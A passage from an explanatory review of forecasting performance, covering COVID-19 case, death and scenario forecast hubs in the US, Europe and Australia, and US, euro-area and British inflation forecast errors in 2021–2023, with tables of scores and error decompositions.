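Evaluators ranked these forecasts by weighted interval score, because anyone can achieve high coverage by giving very wide intervals. Lower scores are better, and narrow intervals that contain the outcome score lowest. Each interval adds its width to the score, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearest edge, multiplied by 2 and divided by the probability the forecast puts outside the interval. For example, if a 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 deaths and the outcome is 30, the width adds 20 and the miss adds 10 × 2 / 0.5 = 40, for a total of 60.

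The full score is a weighted average of the scores for all the intervals and the error of the median. The weights are set so that a forecast with no spread scores its absolute error. The table compares three forecasts with a median of 50, using only a 50% and a 95% interval.

| Forecast | Score if the outcome is 52 | Score if the outcome is 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50, with no spread | 2.0 | 40.0 |
| Narrow (45–55 and 35–65) | 1.7 | 33.3 |
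| Wide (40–60 and 20–80) | 3.0 | 26.6 |

The narrow forecast scores better than the wide one in a quiet week and worse in a surge, although neither predicted the surge. As with squared errors, evaluators divide each model's score by the benchmark's to get a relative score, adjusting for the weeks and places each team skipped.

### Deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Between April 2020 and October 2021 the ensemble had a relative score of 0.61 for deaths (lower is better), the best of any model. Of the 26 models that teams submitted, 17 beat the benchmark, and the worst scored 3.17. The ensemble was the only model to beat the benchmark in every location. Its 95% intervals covered 90% of outcomes, while several teams' intervals covered fewer than 60%. The ensemble rarely made the best forecast, but more than three quarters of its forecasts ranked in the top half.

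Cramer and colleagues looked separately at states going through severe waves and found that models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, a pattern not visible in the averages. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered fewer than 80% of outcomes during the wave. In Louisiana and Michigan, coverage reached 95% or more, but only because the intervals were very wide.

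Case forecasts were much worse than death forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams made from August 2020 to December 2021, about 9.4 million of them for counties and 280,000 for states. Seven models beat a forecast of no change for states, and 11 of 22 did so for the country as a whole. As cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases less than half the time. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's forecasts for one week ahead.

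When cases were rising or falling, the "no change" benchmark beat most teams, even though it always missed the direction. It scored better because its intervals were wider, the same effect as in the table above. Teams also tended to forecast increases most often around the peak, when cases were about to stop rising. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. The ensemble's scores for that final set were its worst of the whole period, and reported cases fell outside its 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

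Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they come later. People who will die in three weeks have often already tested positive, so case counts give an early signal of deaths, but no routine data give a similar signal of cases. Death forecasts were also less useful, because by the time deaths rise it is too late to prevent the infections that caused them.

### Why combining models did not help at turning points

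An ensemble cancels errors that differ between its models, but the Hub's models tended to make similar errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of pairs of models in a subset of the Hub's case models. Within three groups of similar models, the correlation was 0.82.

Averaging 28 equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.60 cuts the typical error by only 22%, compared with 81% if the errors were independent. The real ensemble's average point error for deaths was 66% of the benchmark's, and the best single model's was 67%. This small gap somewhat understates the ensemble's value, since nobody could have known in 2020 which model would be best.

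Dudley and Eisenberg trace the shared errors to shared inputs. Most teams fitted a few standard kinds of model to the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and tuned each model for its individual accuracy. Shared assumptions probably also mattered. Only three of the 26 case models allowed for changes in behaviour during the forecast period, so when people became more or less careful, nearly all the models missed in the same direction.

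Under these conditions, an inaccurate model can still improve an ensemble. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) gives the example of Massachusetts in late November 2021, when deaths were about to rise. It compares three models' four-week-ahead forecasts, which scored 20.4, 38.5 and 123.4 (lower is better). The model that scored 123.4 contributed more to the ensemble's accuracy than the other two because it was the only one in the whole ensemble whose forecast was too high.

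There is only weak evidence that organisers should recruit different kinds of models. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, built every possible ensemble from the models available in five European countries. Ensembles that mixed mechanistic models, which simulate how infection spreads, with statistical ones did no better than those using a single type. Picking the models that had done best over the previous four weeks did not reliably help either. Adding models improved accuracy mostly up to about four models, and slowly after that.

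These results are compatible with the shared-error explanation. If the correlation between models' errors is 0.60, combining four models cuts error by 16%, compared with 22% for 28 models. Two models of different types can make the same mistake if both use the same data and assume that people will keep behaving as they do now. But Becker, Sherratt and colleagues did not test whether choosing models with different errors would help.

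### Europe and Australia

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub copied the American design. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated its forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022, which included Delta and the first Omicron wave. Forecasts were scored relative to a forecast of "no change", so a score below 1 is better than "no change". The typical model did slightly worse, with a median score of 1.04, while the ensemble's was 0.71.

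| European ensemble, median relative score | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

One case usually leads to others within a week, so a four-week case forecast depends on several rounds of infection, and any change in transmission compounds. As in the United States, forecasts did well while trends were stable and badly when they turned. Models handled new variants very differently, which left the ensemble very uncertain when variants emerged.

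Australia got its forecasts from a small group of teams under government contract instead of an open archive. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, evaluated about 100,000 predictions of daily cases that these teams made between July 2020 and December 2022. An average of three teams contributed each week, and they reviewed one another's forecasts before publication. The paper compared each model with the ensemble instead of with a "no change" benchmark, so its scores are not comparable with the American and European ones.

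Until late 2021, the Australian forecasts were well calibrated, with almost exactly half the outcomes falling inside the 50% intervals. Governments were suppressing outbreaks quickly then, and heavy testing found most infections. When Omicron arrived that summer (December and January), the forecasts underestimated the surge, put its peak about two weeks too late, and overestimated cases as it ended. At the same time, the country was reopening, vaccines protected less well against the new variant, a smaller and changing share of infections was being counted, and school holidays reduced contact between people.

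Two teams suspected that their assumptions about testing and immunity were wrong and changed them. When they refitted the models, the other parameters shifted to compensate, and the forecasts changed little. The teams could not tell from case counts alone whether fewer infections were being detected or fewer people were catching the virus, which is the attribution problem described earlier.

Outside information did help a few months later, when genetic data let forecasters predict a rise in Australian cases before it appeared in the counts. In June 2022 cases were falling across the country and the forecasts predicted further declines. On 16 June the teams received genetic data from New South Wales showing how much faster the BA.5 subvariant of Omicron was spreading than its predecessors. After they added this to their models, the next forecasts predicted rises everywhere, while reported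 cases were still falling. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July.

### The Scenario Modeling Hub and the Delta wave

Forecasting COVID-19 cases and deaths several months ahead also requires forecasting variants, vaccination and policy. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, therefore published conditional forecasts, which apply only if stated assumptions hold. Central banks do the same when they assume a path for energy prices. Almost every round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another. Several teams modelled each scenario, and the Hub combined their results.

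*Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* (Truelove, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes the round of projections that nine teams produced in early July 2021. Delta had just become the dominant variant, and reported cases had been near their lowest level in June. The scenarios assumed that Delta was either 40% or 60% more transmissible than the earlier Alpha variant, and that vaccination would level off at either 70% or 80% of eligible people. Most later estimates of Delta's advantage fall between the two assumed values, close to 60%. The table compares the two higher-transmissibility scenarios with what happened, and its last column gives the forecast errors for the 70% vaccination scenario.

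| US weekly peak | Projected, 80% vaccinated | Projected, 70% vaccinated | Reported | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 349,000 | 414,000 | 1,150,000 | +736,000 |
| Hospital admissions | 46,000 | 56,000 | 87,000 | +31,000 |
| Deaths | 4,700 | 6,000 | 14,000 | +8,000 |

Even in the most pessimistic scenario, the median projected peak was little more than a third of the reported peak. That scenario's 95% interval for the peak, 140,000 to 1,525,000 cases, did include the reported peak. But weekly reported cases were above the 95% intervals of all four scenarios for the first nine weeks. The projections were better at predicting where the wave would be worst. Seven of the ten states with the highest projected case rates for July were among the ten with the highest reported rates.

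Evaluators disagree about how well the projections timed the peak. Truelove and colleagues call the timing relatively accurate, while Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, judge that the projections missed both the timing and the size. The projected peak was in mid to late September, and the actual peak came around the start of the month. An error of a few weeks is good for a six-month outlook but too large for planning hospital staffing.

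The assumption about transmissibility was right but the result was very wrong, and both papers point to other things that changed at the same time. Protection from vaccines and past infection faded faster than expected, and eight of the nine teams had not included any fading. Delta also differed from earlier variants in its severity and in the time between one infection and the next. Most places had dropped mask mandates, and people had become less cautious during the early-summer lull.

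These errors multiply. If each infected person infects 1.1 others, weekly cases roughly double after eight rounds of infection (1.1⁸ = 2.1), which take less than two months. If only one of transmissibility, contacts between people or the share of people who can be infected is 10% higher than the model assumes, cases reach 4.6 times their starting level. Adding up the separate effects of all three errors gives 9.5 times, but together they give 21 times. More than half of that final figure comes from interaction between the errors, which the scenarios could not capture by varying only transmissibility and vaccination.

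### How often the assumptions held

The Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, most of which included two uncertain factors. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of these factors against later data, and in 14 cases the true value fell between the two assumed values. They could not check the assumptions about distancing and other restrictions because they lacked data, and behaviour is one suspected cause of the projection errors during the Delta wave.

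Events outside the scenarios did more damage to the projections. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that was not in the scenarios became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Another round was never published because Omicron had made it obsolete. Publishing projections also took an average of five weeks after the scenarios were fixed, which is a long time when a variant can become dominant in two months.

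To judge the models separately from their assumptions, Howerton and colleagues kept only the scenarios closest to reality and dropped all weeks after an unanticipated variant took over. That left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. The combined projections for these clearly beat a forecast of no change, with relative scores of 0.54 for cases, 0.61 for hospital admissions and 0.42 for deaths, where a score below 1 is better than no change. Their 95% intervals covered about 79% of outcomes, against about 40% for a typical single team. They were still poor at turning points, and the median projection identified only 24% of the periods in which numbers rose.

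If the models had been right about how the epidemic worked, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the best projections, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, a scenario with less accurate assumptions, or one that a new variant had already made out of date, scored better, so some projections were accurate by luck.

The Scenario Modeling Hub did best in the first Omicron wave. Its assumptions about the variant drew on early data from South Africa, and the true values all fell within their range. Its three-month projections of cases and hospital admissions were more accurate than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which used newer data. Howerton and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that fewer things were changing, because Omicron could infect most people despite their immunity and American behaviour was fairly stable that winter. In Australia,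 Omicron arrived during reopening and a change in testing, and the forecasts were the worst of the three years.

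## US inflation in 2021 and 2022

US inflation had been low for more than three decades before 2021. Inflation forecasters therefore had a long run of stable data, which epidemiologists lacked, and it misled them. Annual consumer price inflation rose from 1.3% in December 2020 to 9.1% in June 2022, then fell to 3.4% by December 2023.

### How far off the forecasts were

Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, collected the forecasts of 2021 inflation that the main American sources published that year. He measured actual inflation as the average of the twelve monthly changes in the consumer price index (CPI), each converted to an annual rate. That average was 6.93%.

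| Source | First forecast made in 2021 | Last forecast made in 2021 | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2.5% | 4.6% | 3.89% | +3.04 |
| Blue Chip, a monthly survey of business economists | 2.0% | 4.6% | 3.37% | +3.56 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.9% | 3.4% | 2.65% | +4.28 |
| The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee | 2.4% | 5.3% | 3.83% | +3.10 |

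The four sources did not forecast the same quantity, so their errors are not strictly comparable. The Fed's committee forecasts the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which usually rises more slowly than the CPI. Measured the same way, PCE inflation was 5.96% in 2021, which cuts the committee's error from +3.1 to +2.1. The Blue Chip economists forecast how much higher the average price level would be in 2021 than in 2020. The actual increase was 4.7%, well below the rise from December to December, because prices were still close to their 2020 level early in the year. By this measure, their last forecast was almost exactly right.

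The averages also mix January forecasts with autumn ones, made when most of the year's data had come in, so the first forecasts are a fairer test. All four sources began the year forecasting inflation between 1.9% and 2.5%, and actual inflation on any of these three measures was roughly double that or more.

Forecasters then caught up slowly. The Blue Chip average forecast rose in every month of 2021, with eleven upward revisions in a row. If each revision had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 2,000. Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, tested whether forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where they worked, also adjusted too slowly. When forecasters make full use of new information, the size of their latest revision doesn't help predict the remaining error. In 21 of the 54 economies tested, upward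 revisions tended to be too small, and the economies where this tendency was strongest also had the largest errors in 2021 and 2022.

Forecasters commonly underestimated inflation, both in the US and in other countries. The average world error in the IMF's annual inflation forecasts was −0.1 percentage points from 2010 to 2019, +1.7 in 2021 and about +3.2 in 2022. The IMF's error for the US was smaller in 2022 than in 2021 because it had raised its US forecast sharply in January 2022.

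### What pushed prices up

In early 2021, economists disagreed about whether US relief spending would cause high inflation. The three relief packages of 2020 and 2021 were about four and a half times as large, relative to the economy, as the 2009 stimulus, according to *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2023). Optimists thought that even a very strong recovery would add little to inflation. They believed that inflation responds only weakly to low unemployment (a flat Phillips curve) and that the public would keep expecting low inflation. Critics, including Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, warned that so much spending could overheat the labour market, make the curve steeper and unsettle expectations.

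Inflation rose even further than the critics had forecast, but at first for a different reason from the one they gave. Bernanke and Blanchard model wages, prices, and people's short-run and long-run inflation expectations with four linked equations. Their wage equation, estimated on data from 1990 to 2019, predicts wage growth from 2020 to early 2023 reasonably well, so there is little sign that the relationship changed. It also implies that a tight labour market by itself adds little to wage growth, eventually about 0.6 percentage points if vacancies rise from 1 to 1.5 per unemployed person.

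Most of the early inflation came from prices rising faster than wages could explain. Food and energy were a large part of this. By one set of estimates, a 10% rise in energy prices relative to wages eventually raises overall prices by about 1%, and a 10% rise in food prices raises them by about 1.9%. Shortages also contributed. Lockdowns moved spending from services to goods, and durable goods rose from about 10% to about 13% of consumer spending. A lack of microchips and other parts cut US vehicle production from an annual rate of 11.7 million in July 2020 to under 9 million in autumn 2021. Prices jumped where supply had reached its limit but did not fall nearly as much where demand had dropped, so the shift in spending raised average prices.

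Bernanke and Blanchard measure shortages by how often Americans searched Google for the word "shortage", which explained prices far better than the shipping and delivery indices they tried. These searches barely changed before 2020, so they had to include the pandemic years when they estimated the price equation. Its close fit to 2021 and 2022 is therefore no evidence that anyone could have used it to forecast inflation. In January 2021 nobody had the data to estimate what shortages would do. A forecaster would also have needed the future path of food and energy prices, which commodity futures traders did not foresee. US crude oil rose from under $70 a barrel in late summer 2021 to over $100 for most of March to July 2022, after the war in Ukraine began, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research, in *Unpacking the Causes of Pandemic-Era Inflation in the US*.

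Koch and Noureldin compare, across countries, the IMF's errors in forecasting 2021 core inflation, which excludes food and energy. The IMF underestimated inflation most in countries where output recovered faster than expected, where strong demand did most to lengthen delivery times, where goods prices rose fastest relative to services, and where vacancies rose most relative to unemployment. Each percentage point of unexpected growth was associated with 0.4 points of unexpected inflation, compared with 0.15 in the pre-pandemic relationship, which suggests that some economies were reaching the limits of supply. These are correlations, some across fewer than 30 countries. The goods-price correlation is also partly circular, because core inflation includes goods prices.

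In *The drivers of post-pandemic inflation*, Giannone and Primiceri (2024) attribute more than half of the rise in US inflation, and more than half of its fall, to demand. They estimate a model of GDP and consumer prices on data from 1997 to 2019, use it to forecast both from the end of 2019, and sort the forecast errors by direction. If output and prices are both higher than forecast, they attribute the error to demand. If prices are higher and output is lower, they attribute it to supply.

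Giannone and Primiceri argue that a central bank that reliably holds inflation near 2% responds to a supply shock by keeping monetary policy tight, so the shock reduces output and hardly moves prices. Inflation can then reach 7% only if demand is unusually strong or the bank is unusually tolerant of inflation, and they count that tolerance as demand too. The method assumes that the pandemic did not change how the economy responds to shocks, which is a strong assumption for these years. They reply that a weaker response by the central bank would itself loosen policy, so their conclusion would stand.

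Much of the disagreement is about how far back to trace causes. Bernanke and Blanchard treat energy prices as an outside cause in their equation, while Giannone and Primiceri trace the rise in energy prices mostly to the global recovery. Bernanke and Blanchard agree that demand was the main force behind food and energy prices early on. The two sides differ more on whether a supply shock can cause high inflation without the central bank allowing it. *Quantifying the Inflationary Impact of Fiscal Stimulus Under Supply Constraints* (Di Giovanni, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues, 2023) attributes roughly two-thirds of US inflation between December 2019 and June 2022 to demand. Any such share depends partly on convention, because stimulus and shortages interacted.

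Forecasters knew the size of the stimulus already announced, and the IMF study also tests whether they ignored it. Among 34 advanced economies, an extra 10% of GDP in stimulus announced by the end of 2020 was associated with a core inflation forecast error 0.7 percentage points higher. Without Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, the figure falls to about 0.2 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Stimulus also did not predict errors in the IMF's growth forecasts. Koch and Noureldin infer that forecasters estimated the boost to spending about right but overestimated how much supply could expand. Part of the US error has a simpler explanation, because the last $1.9 trillion of stimulus became law in March 2021, two months after the IMF forecasts in the study.

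### Forecasting 2021 with data from the 1970s

Stevanović asks whether a forecaster at the end of 2020 could have predicted inflation correctly just by noticing that the situation resembled the 1970s. He does not try to settle how much of the inflation came from demand and how much from supply.

He begins with a simple equation in which this month's inflation depends on last month's inflation and last month's surprise. Estimated on data from 1960 to 2020, it forecasts 3.52% for 2021. He argues that the forecast is too low because the high-inflation years from 1973 to 1980 supply only 96 of the 732 months in the sample. His estimates imply that inflation tends to return to about 8.3% in those years and to about 3.5% over the whole sample, which fits a mean of about 2.8% in the other 636 months (0.13 × 8.3 + 0.87 × 2.8 ≈ 3.5). A forecast that drifts towards 3.5% cannot get near 7%, even if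 the equation describes the average month well.

Statistical tests for breaks could not have helped, because in December 2020 no data yet reflected the new pattern. Models that adapt to new data had the same problem. One that switches between a low-inflation and a high-inflation state gave the high state almost no probability. One whose coefficients drift over time did worst of all, because falling prices during the lockdowns pushed its forecasts in the wrong direction. Five machine learning models using 128 data series did worse than the simple equation. Even when Stevanović re-estimated that equation every month during 2021, its forecasts had not risen much above 5% by September.

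Older consumers, who were more likely to remember high inflation, made somewhat better forecasts. In February 2021, respondents over 60 in the New York Fed's survey of consumers expected inflation of 4.0%, compared with 3.0% for those under 40. By the middle of the year, the older group expected nearly 6% and the younger group less than 5%. Experience is a plausible reason, but other differences between the age groups could also explain the gap. Older respondents had also expected about half a point more than younger ones before 2020, when inflation was low, so they were probably less accurate in ordinary years.

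Stevanović looked for the same effect in two large language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. He gave both the same data and asked them to forecast 2021 inflation as an economist who had worked through the 1970s or as one who started in the mid-2000s. With data to the end of 2020, the older persona's forecast was 3.9% and the younger one's was 2.4%. Both models' training data almost certainly included the actual outcome, so he relies only on the gap between the personas and assumes that this knowledge affected both equally. It may not have, since a prompt about the oil embargo could lead a model to draw on articles that compare the 1970s with 2021. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how prompts steer a model than of how well economists forecast.

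He then corrects the simple equation in four ways. The first, an intercept correction, takes the errors that the early-1978 version of the equation made over the next twelve months and adds them to the forecasts for 2021. This gives 6.83%, almost exactly the outcome. Because that result depends on a single starting month, the second method adds the average error over all starting months from 1973 to 1980. The third re-estimates the whole equation on 1973–1980 alone. The fourth uses all the data but gives most weight to months when oil prices were growing about as fast as in December 2020. The last column of the table is the average size of the twelve monthly errors.

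| Method, using data to December 2020 | Forecast for 2021 | Error | Average monthly miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation on 1960–2020 data | 3.52% | +3.41 | 3.5 |
| Intercept correction, errors from 1978–79 | 6.83% | +0.10 | 2.8 |
| Intercept correction, average errors from 1973–80 | 5.00% | +1.93 | 2.6 |
| Equation re-estimated on 1973–1980 | 6.19% | +0.74 | 2.1 |
| Equation weighted by oil price growth | 7.82% | −0.89 | 1.9 |
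| Switching between two states | 3.29% | +3.64 | 3.8 |
| Machine learning, average of five models | 3.00% | +3.93 | 4.2 |
| Drifting coefficients | 1.73% | +5.20 | 5.3 |

The four methods that draw on the 1970s all beat those that do not. But the one with the most accurate forecast for the year had the least accurate monthly forecasts of the four. It forecast 8.3% for August, when the outcome was 3.4%, and 4.7% for October, when the outcome was 11.5%, and its errors happened to cancel out. Stevanović defends judging by the year, because policymakers needed to know whether 2021 would be a year of high inflation. That is reasonable, but by that standard the closeness of 6.83% to 6.93% is unimportant, because a forecast of 5% or 8% would have given policymakers the same warning.

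### How much the analogy depended on hindsight

The forecast depends on the choice of 1978 as the starting point. Stevanović shows that starting points from September 1977 to April 1979 give forecasts between 6% and 8%, while some in 1974 and 1975 give negative inflation, because a recession then brought inflation down. A forecaster who agreed that 2021 looked like the 1970s could still have made a poor forecast by starting from the wrong part of the decade.

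Re-estimating the equation is less fragile. Of 56 combinations of start and end years, 34 give forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%, all far closer to actual inflation than the uncorrected forecast. Re-estimating also came closest for five of eight other price indices, and weighting by oil prices came closest for the remaining three. Still, the estimates are not very stable. For the same equation and the same years, 1973 to 1980, one software package gives 6.19% and another 7.69%. With only 96 months of data, small differences in how a program searches for the best fit can matter.

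He also tried the approach on 1979, using the first oil shock as the precedent. The uncorrected equation forecast 8.00%, against an outcome of 12.45%. The intercept correction gave 12.92% and re-estimation gave 9.08%, while weighting by oil prices gave 7.71%, slightly worse than the uncorrected forecast. This is useful evidence, but inflation surged in both 1979 and 2021, so the tests don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm in periods such as 2010 and 2011, when oil prices climbed but inflation did not surge.

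Stevanović points to rising oil prices, loose policy and an index of supply-chain pressure as signals available to forecasters in December 2020. The New York Fed did not launch that index until January 2022, although the freight costs and delivery times behind it were public earlier.

The full paper dates from 2026, but he says he applied the 1970s analogy in May 2021 and got forecasts far above any others available. He had lived through hyperinflation in Yugoslavia and had just co-written the study that used forecast errors from the 2008 financial crisis to forecast the pandemic recession. Inflation had already picked up by May 2021, so high inflation was easier to forecast than in December 2020, but he still forecast it months before most surveys caught up.

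The 1970s were as poor a guide to inflation after 2021 as the 2008 crisis had been to the recovery from the lockdowns. Run beyond the first year, the equation estimated on 1973–1980 data settles at about 8% inflation and the version weighted by oil prices heads for about 14%, because neither includes anything that would bring inflation back down.

### The fall in inflation

The professional forecasters who had missed the rise in inflation were the most accurate as it fell. This finding comes from *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026), a study by an economist at the European Central Bank. He built a neural network that estimates the persistent part of US inflation from 122 monthly indicators, and re-estimated it every month from December 2020 to November 2023. He then compared its forecasts of average inflation over the next twelve months with those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters and several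 simpler methods.

The table splits twelve quarterly surveys into the six made while inflation was rising (first quarter of 2021 to second quarter of 2022) and the six made while it was falling (third quarter of 2022 to fourth quarter of 2023). All figures are in percentage points. The "no change" forecast is the average inflation of the past year.

| Forecast | Mean error, rise | Root mean squared error, rise | Mean error, fall | Root mean squared error, fall | Root mean squared error, whole period |
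|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | +3.91 | 4.29 | −0.24 | 0.51 | 3.05 |
| Neural network | +0.45 | 2.15 | −1.15 | 2.13 | 2.14 |
| Equation on the last 12 months of inflation | +1.46 | 2.47 | −1.33 | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| Trend model with changing volatility | +1.19 | 2.82 | −1.93 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| "No change" | +1.66 | 3.46 | −2.46 | 3.02 | 3.25 |

In the first quarter of 2021, the survey forecast for inflation over the next year was 2.2%, but the actual rate was 7.3%. In the third quarter, when inflation was already high, the forecast was 2.8% and the actual rate was 8.1%. The survey forecasts were 24% worse than a "no change" forecast while inflation was rising and 83% better while it was falling. They were 6% better over the whole period, but that figure doesn't reflect their accuracy in either phase.

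The neural network forecast 3.9% in early 2021, still far too low but much closer than the survey, and 6.8% in the third quarter of that year. In the third quarter of 2022 it forecast about 8%, but inflation over the following year was a little over 3%. (The table shows one of two versions of the network, and the other performed similarly.) Montes-Galdón traces the overshoot to employment data. In 2021 the labour market tightened before inflation rose, so the re-estimated network gave those data a large weight. In June 2022 they accounted for more than half of the rise since 2019 in its estimate of trend inflation. When inflation then fell while the labour market stayed tight, that weight made the forecasts too high, and the network needed several more months of data to reduce it.

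The network's advantage during the rise is also less certain than the survey's advantage during the fall. The professionals published their forecasts at the time, whereas Montes-Galdón designed the network after the episode. Each estimation used only months up to the forecast date, but with data as revised by September 2026. The simple equation on the last 12 months of inflation was just as accurate as the network over the whole period. Both advantages are also based on few independent observations, because forecasts for the next twelve months made three months apart overlap by nine months.

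The professionals may have forecast the fall in inflation well because they understood by the summer of 2022 that shortages were easing and that the Fed's rate rises would slow spending. Or they may have kept expecting inflation to return to its old level, as they had in 2021, until it did. In that case they resembled the old model in the four-period example. Both explanations probably played a part, but the forecast errors alone can't show how much each contributed.

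Averaging the survey with the equation based on the last 12 months of inflation would have given a mean error of about +2.7 in the rise and −0.8 in the fall. That is better than the survey alone in the rise and the equation alone in the fall. To do better still, a forecaster would have had to use the equation until the middle of 2022 and then switch to the survey, when inflation was at its peak and the survey's most recent forecasts had missed by about five points.

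## Europe's inflation forecasts during the energy shock

European forecasters faced the same pandemic and shortages as American forecasters, and then a far larger rise in natural gas prices. Annual inflation peaked in October 2022, at 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain. Central banks mostly take future energy prices from the markets instead of forecasting them, so their staff can later separate the error caused by those assumed prices from the error in the rest of the forecast.

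### Splitting the error of a conditional forecast

The Bank of England normally bases its forecasts on four assumptions. Its interest rate follows the path that financial markets expect, and the government carries out its announced tax and spending plans. The pound follows a path halfway between staying at its current value and moving as interest rates at home and abroad imply. Oil and gas prices follow futures prices, which are agreed today for later delivery. Staff run these assumptions through their models, then they and policymakers adjust the results using judgement.

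Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, stresses that a forecast based on market prices is not necessarily what policymakers think will happen. The European Central Bank (ECB) also relies on market prices. One advantage of using them is that a central bank doesn't have to publish a forecast of its own future decisions.

To find out why a forecast was wrong, staff rerun the models with the actual energy prices. The change in the forecast is the part of the error due to wrong assumptions. The rest includes errors from wrong equations, wrong judgements and any shocks the assumptions don't cover.

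Suppose a model adds 0.2 percentage points to inflation for every 10% rise in gas prices. The forecaster assumes gas prices will stay flat and forecasts 2% inflation, but gas prices double and inflation reaches 6%. Rerunning the model with the actual gas price gives 4%, so the gas price assumption accounts for 2 points of the error and the model for the other 2.

Now suppose the true effect of gas prices was twice as large as the model estimated. Correcting the model alone would not have improved the forecast, because the forecaster expected no change in gas prices. The last 2 points of the error come from the two mistakes interacting, but the usual method counts them all as model error. If staff instead rerun the forecast with a better model built afterwards, all 4 points appear to come from the gas price assumption.

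### The European Central Bank

ECB staff forecasts of inflation one quarter ahead became much less accurate between mid-2021 and early 2023. They were too low as inflation rose and too high in the first quarter of 2023, when it fell. Forecasts made a year ahead also became less accurate.

*What explains recent errors in the inflation projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022) attributes about three-quarters of the errors in 2021 and the first quarter of 2022 to wrong assumptions, mostly because energy prices rose unexpectedly. That share then fell during 2022. Food prices rose unexpectedly, and so did prices other than food and energy as economies reopened and supply problems continued.

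The ECB (2024) found that from late 2001 to 2019, wrong oil price assumptions explained a median of about 90% of the error in forecasting energy inflation one quarter ahead. From 2020 to 2023, they explained about 40%.

Gas prices had moved away from oil prices and the gas assumptions were also badly wrong, so the other 60% of the forecast error was not necessarily model error. The model used oil as a guide to all energy prices, which had worked well until the link between oil and gas prices weakened. Staff have since added gas as a separate influence.

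Even that was not enough. With perfect knowledge of oil and gas prices, the updated models would still have forecast energy inflation significantly too low in 2022 and far too high in the first quarter of 2023. The ECB suggests three reasons:

- **Retail price setting.** Households don't pay the wholesale price. Some have fixed contracts and others pay regulated tariffs, and the rules differ between countries, so the same wholesale price can reach bills within weeks in one country and after a year in another.
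- **Government measures.** Many governments capped prices, cut energy taxes or paid part of the bill. Caps hold prices down, so by themselves they cannot explain why energy inflation in 2022 was higher than the models implied. They fit the error of early 2023 better.
- **Non-linear pass-through.** The models assume that a price rise five times as large has five times the effect. Firms may absorb a small rise in costs but pass on a large one quickly.

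Part of the non-linearity may be arithmetic. If a household bill consists of €60 in taxes and network charges and €20 of gas, doubling the gas price raises the bill by 25%. Once the gas costs €100, doubling its price again raises the bill by 63%. A model estimated on years of cheap gas would underestimate the second rise.

ECB staff also built a larger model to explain inflation excluding food and energy. In the model, most of the rise comes from supply, particularly gas prices and disrupted supply chains, and demand becomes important only from 2022. The unexplained part grows significantly from 2022 onwards. The ECB takes this as a possible sign of non-linear effects, though it could equally come from something the model leaves out.

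### Other forecasters made the same errors

International institutions and private forecasters missed euro area inflation in the same direction as the ECB and by similar amounts. Bernanke compared six central banks' forecasts of inflation one year ahead. The table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Central bank | 2015–2019 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
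|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| ECB | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

Canada and Norway had the smallest errors in the last period. Both export gas, which may be one reason, but their forecasts were still off by at least three percentage points. The comparison is approximate because the countries faced different shocks and measure inflation differently.

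Bernanke concludes that global shocks mattered more than anything particular to one central bank, and that large errors were probably inevitable. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less so, because forecasters who share a method will also make the same error, and most of these banks took energy prices from futures and expected inflation to return to about 2%. Bernanke acknowledges that any failings in method were typical of central banks in general.

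### The Bank of England and the 11.1% peak

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return to about 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the fourth quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates where that error came from.

| Source of the error | Percentage points |
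|---|---|
| Energy prices higher than assumed | about 4 |
| Other world export prices higher than forecast, with their usual effect on UK prices | almost 1 |
| Export prices having a larger and faster effect than usual | about 2 |
| Everything else | about 1 |

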